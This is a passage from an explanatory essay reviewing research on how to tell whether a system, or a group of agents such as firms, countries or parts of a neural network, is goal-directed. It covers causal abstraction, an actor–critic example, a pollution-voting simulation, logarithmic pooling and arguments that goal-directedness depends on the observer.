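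The rock is a problem for this score too. If an observer treats the rock's size as a choice among eight sizes, only one of which blocks the pipe, the rock gets the highest possible score, ln 8, or about 2.1. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that experiments like Kenton's might help, since a real goal should still predict behaviour when circumstances change. Even without that addition, their method requires running other policies in the same surroundings, which is easy in a simulated grid but not in a country.

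### When several agents count as one

Jørgensen and colleagues asked when one can treat a group as a single agent. They start by defining an agent as anything in a causal model that responds rationally to a utility function in every situation it may face. A rational response is usually a *best response*, which is a policy with the highest expected utility given everyone else's policies.

Everything meets this definition for a utility function that values all outcomes equally. Even a rock is an agent in this sense, but calling it one doesn't help us predict anything. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent *non-trivial* only if its policy differs between at least two situations. This excludes rocks and thermostats, whose rules never change, but still includes some things without a purpose. For example, a gate that rusts in a wet climate responds differently to a push than it would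 in a dry one, and it meets the definition if all outcomes have equal value.

Researchers move from members to groups using *causal abstraction*, a way of checking whether a simple model of cause and effect is faithful to a more detailed one. For example, a detailed model of a firm might include every employee's decisions, while a simple model has the firm make one decision. When the government raises a tax, an analyst can work out how each employee responds and add up the results, or she can translate the tax rise into the simple model and work out how the firm responds. The simple model is an abstraction of the detailed one if both methods give the same answer for every change she can translate, and when nothing changes. The employees form a collective agent if the firm in the simple model meets the definition of an agent.

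Whether agents with the same goal form a collective agent can depend on how they reason about one another. Suppose Ada and Bram each choose between an old café and a new one. Both get a utility of 2 if they meet at the new café, 1 if they meet at the old one and 0 if they miss each other. A single agent choosing for both would always pick the new café. But if each expects the other at the old café, neither gains by going to the new one, so they may keep meeting at the old one. Ada and Bram are therefore not a collective agent, although Kenton and colleagues' procedure would merge them. They would become one if each assumed, when choosing, that the other would adapt, because both would then go to the new café.

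Jørgensen and colleagues also proved that a group can't be a non-trivial agent if its members all keep the same policies whatever happens elsewhere. For example, if 100 shops all keep to fixed opening hours, the chain as a whole can't be adapting its hours to its customers. The result requires that every setting of the simple model correspond to something in the detailed one, and that the simple model keep all the information the members respond to. An umbrella stall that opens only when it rains has a fixed policy, but if an observer records the month and not the weather, the stall will seem to change its policy in a rainier year.

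So a group can't adapt unless at least one of its members does. But it may still have a goal that none of its members has. One example is an *actor–critic* program, which learns by trial and error. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and its objective is to minimise (actual reward − predicted reward)². The actor's objective is to choose the action with the highest predicted reward. The program as a whole has the goal of getting reward, though neither part has that objective.

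A firm might work the same way. A forecaster paid for accuracy predicts that one product will earn 3 million and another 5 million. A manager who simply follows the forecasts launches the second. If costs change so that the first would earn 6 million, the forecaster revises the prediction and the manager switches. Together they act like one agent that wants profit, even if neither cares about it.

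Kenton and colleagues had suggested modelling the actor and critic as one agent, but had not shown why this was justified. Jørgensen and colleagues proved that the one-agent model is a valid abstraction and that the combined agent maximises the reward. This matters for safety because looking at the actor or the critic alone might suggest that the program has no incentive to influence the world around it.

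The proof assumes that the critic is accurate about every action, including those the actor doesn't take. A real forecaster might have little reason to be accurate about those, because if she underestimates a product, the manager never launches it and no sales figures reveal the mistake. The abstraction also doesn't cover interference with the critic. If a rival bribed the forecaster, the firm would stop acting as though it wanted profit.

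### Five countries voting on pollution

Jørgensen and colleagues then simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens between them, in which each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

aq − bq² − dQ²,

where q is pollution by the citizen's own country and Q is the world total. The numbers a, b and d differ from person to person. Citizens therefore benefit from some pollution at home, but the benefit eventually declines, and they mind world pollution more and more as it rises.

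The simulation used three voting rules. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, citizens report their utility functions and the country picks the level with the highest total utility, with payments that make honest reporting each citizen's best strategy. Under median voting, the country picks the middle value of its citizens' preferred levels. Under the random dictator rule, a randomly chosen citizen decides.

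Jørgensen and colleagues then lowered the benefit that citizens get from pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated the new equilibrium, in which nobody would gain by voting differently. They tried to predict it with a simple model in which each country is one agent with the utility function

Aq − Bq² − DQ².

In equilibrium, such a country chooses q = A/(2B) − (D/B)Q. To estimate D/B for each country, they changed preferences only in the other countries and measured how that country's pollution responded to the world total. They then trained a neural network on 1,000 simulated changes in citizens' preferences to predict A/B for each country from those changes.

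The translation depends on the voting rule. Ignoring world pollution, suppose three citizens have the utilities 2q − q², 4q − q² and 12q − q². Their preferred levels are 1, 2 and 6. Their total utility, 18q − 3q², is highest at a level of 3, while the median preferred level is 2. If a tax changes the third citizen's utility to 10q − q², the level that maximises total utility falls to about 2.7, but the median stays at 2.

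They tested the model on 500 new changes. The baseline in the table always predicts the pollution levels from before any change. For the random dictator, it predicts the average of those levels over many draws.

| Voting rule | Reduction in error | Baseline error | Error with countries as agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 95.0% | 1.254 | 0.062 |
| Median | 88.6% | 1.248 | 0.142 |
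| Random dictator | −9.3% | 4.645 | 5.077 |

The result for the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism follows almost entirely from the set-up. The sum of the citizens' utility functions has the same form as each citizen's, so each country is exactly the agent that the simple model describes. The small remaining error comes from the network's imperfect translation.

The result for median voting is more informative, because nothing guaranteed that the middle voter's choices would fit the formula. But the simulation drew the preferences of everyone within a country from the same ranges, and the simple model assumed that changes in a country's own preferences affected only A/B and not D/B. The baseline also isn't a rival theory, since it ignores the tax or campaign. A similar network trained to predict pollution directly, without treating countries as agents, would have been a more revealing comparison.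 Without it, we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from treating countries as agents and how much from the network.

The simple model fails under the random dictator rule because nobody can tell from the citizens' preferences who will be chosen by lot. But once someone is chosen, the country acts exactly on that person's utility function. It may be more accurate to call the country an agent whose goals change at random than to say it isn't an agent.

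No country in the simulation had to choose between gambles, so any function that ranked the outcomes the same way would have led to the same pollution levels. The predictions therefore don't show that the countries have vNM utility functions. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and say they preferred simplicity to realism.

### When every member gains by joining

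A group can pass this test even if some of its members would be better off outside it. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) asked when every member gains by joining. Their paper supplies some of the mathematics that Ngo's theory of coalitions lacked. They focused mainly on the parts of a neural network, but the results apply to any group that fits their assumptions.

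They represent each agent by a probability for every outcome. The probability measures how strongly the agent both expects and favours the outcome, and its logarithm is the agent's utility for that outcome. They chose the logarithm because developers train language models to give high log-probabilities to the text in their training data.

The group combines its members' probabilities by *logarithmic pooling*. For each outcome, it calculates

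P₁(outcome)^β₁ × P₂(outcome)^β₂ × …,

where the weights β₁, β₂ and so on add up to 1, and then rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1 too. This amounts to taking a weighted sum of the members' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem. A member gains by joining if its expected utility is higher under the group's probabilities than under its own.

Suppose Ada and Bram both favour a library but differ about the alternatives. With equal weights, pooling multiplies their probabilities for each option and takes the square root, which gives 0.83 for the library and √(0.16 × 0.01) = 0.04 for each of the others. Dividing these by their total, 0.91, gives the pooled probabilities. The table compares them with a simple average.

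| | Library | Park | Theatre | Ada's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada alone | 83% | 16% | 1% | −0.49 |
| Bram alone | 83% | 1% | 16% | – |
| Logarithmic pooling | 91% | 4% | 4% | −0.45 |
| Simple average | 83% | 8.5% | 8.5% | −0.70 |

Logarithmic pooling benefits both members because it makes the library more likely and gives little weight to anything either strongly opposes. The simple average, which is equivalent to picking one of them at random to decide, leaves both worse off. Lee and colleagues proved that averaging can never benefit one member without harming another.

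With only two possible outcomes, logarithmic pooling can't make every member gain either. If Ada gives the park an 80 per cent chance and Bram gives it 60 per cent, pooling with equal weights gives about 71 per cent. Bram gains, since he also favours the park, but Ada loses. The group's probability always lies between the members' own, so at least one member's favoured outcome becomes less likely than that member thought it was. With three or more outcomes everyone can gain, but for some groups no choice of weights makes this happen.

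Lee and colleagues also found that an agent may gain by joining a group while one of its own parts loses. For example, an alliance could benefit a firm but harm its research department. They proved that any agent can be split into any number of different sub-agents whose pooled probabilities equal its own, so an observer can't identify a group's members from its behaviour alone.

These results are harder to apply to people, who often expect things they don't want. The comparison also assumes that Ada would get her own probabilities if she stayed outside the group, although a villager acting alone usually can't build a library. Part of her gain doesn't come from cooperation, because on her own she picks the library only 83 per cent of the time. She would do better still, with a utility of −0.19, if she always picked it.

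### Whether the answer depends on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score like MacDermott and colleagues' measures how well a system fits the observer's model rather than a property of the system itself.

MacDermott and colleagues' score depends on the mouse's surroundings, and in two of their examples it is zero whatever the mouse wants. In a grid without cheese, a mouse looking for cheese does no better than one wandering at random. If a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, a mouse that wants to reach the black hole can't be distinguished from a random one either. They can accept these results because they treat the score as a measure of evidence, and a mouse can have a goal even when there is no evidence for it.

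The exact goal is harder to identify. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. An experimenter can test this by replacing the cheese with bread, but finer distinctions will always remain. A firm may want profit, profit this year, or more profit than its rivals. These distinctions don't matter to an observer as long as the possible goals all lead to the same choices, but they could matter for a machine with more options than the firm.

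Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice competing for the same cheese. If one moves away from it, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. The calculations soon become unmanageable because they grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Jørgensen and colleagues' approach offers a partial answer, since five countries are much easier to analyse than 1,000 citizens. But someone still has to solve the detailed model, or observe the real system, often enough to check that the simpler model works.

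Looking inside a system may not settle what its goal is either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's internal settings which task it had learnt. The program did no better than chance. They acknowledge that its limits may partly explain this result, but argue that networks can achieve the same goal in too many different ways for anyone to identify it from their settings. They don't object to measures of goal-directedness as practical tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions. For safety, they would prefer to observe how agents behave together in realistic simulations.

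Abel and colleagues claim that agency depends on the observer's frame, and they apply this to a system's boundary, the source of its actions, its goals and its ability to adapt. Kenton and colleagues accept that the results of their own procedure similarly depend on how the system is modelled. If a model of a firm includes sales but leaves out profit, the procedure may identify sales as the firm's goal.

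An answer can depend on a frame without being arbitrary. A passenger on a moving train is at rest relative to her seat and moving relative to the platform, and both are facts. Similarly, someone has to choose which variables describe the five countries and which changes to consider, but that choice doesn't guarantee the simple model will predict well. With the same variables and kinds of change, the model predicted well for median voting but not for the random dictator.

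Some frames also remain useful under a wider range of changes than others. One analyst may model a country as pursuing its cabinet's aims, and another as pursuing its voters' aims. Both may correctly predict how the country will respond to a new tax, but perhaps only the second model will still work after an election replaces the cabinet.
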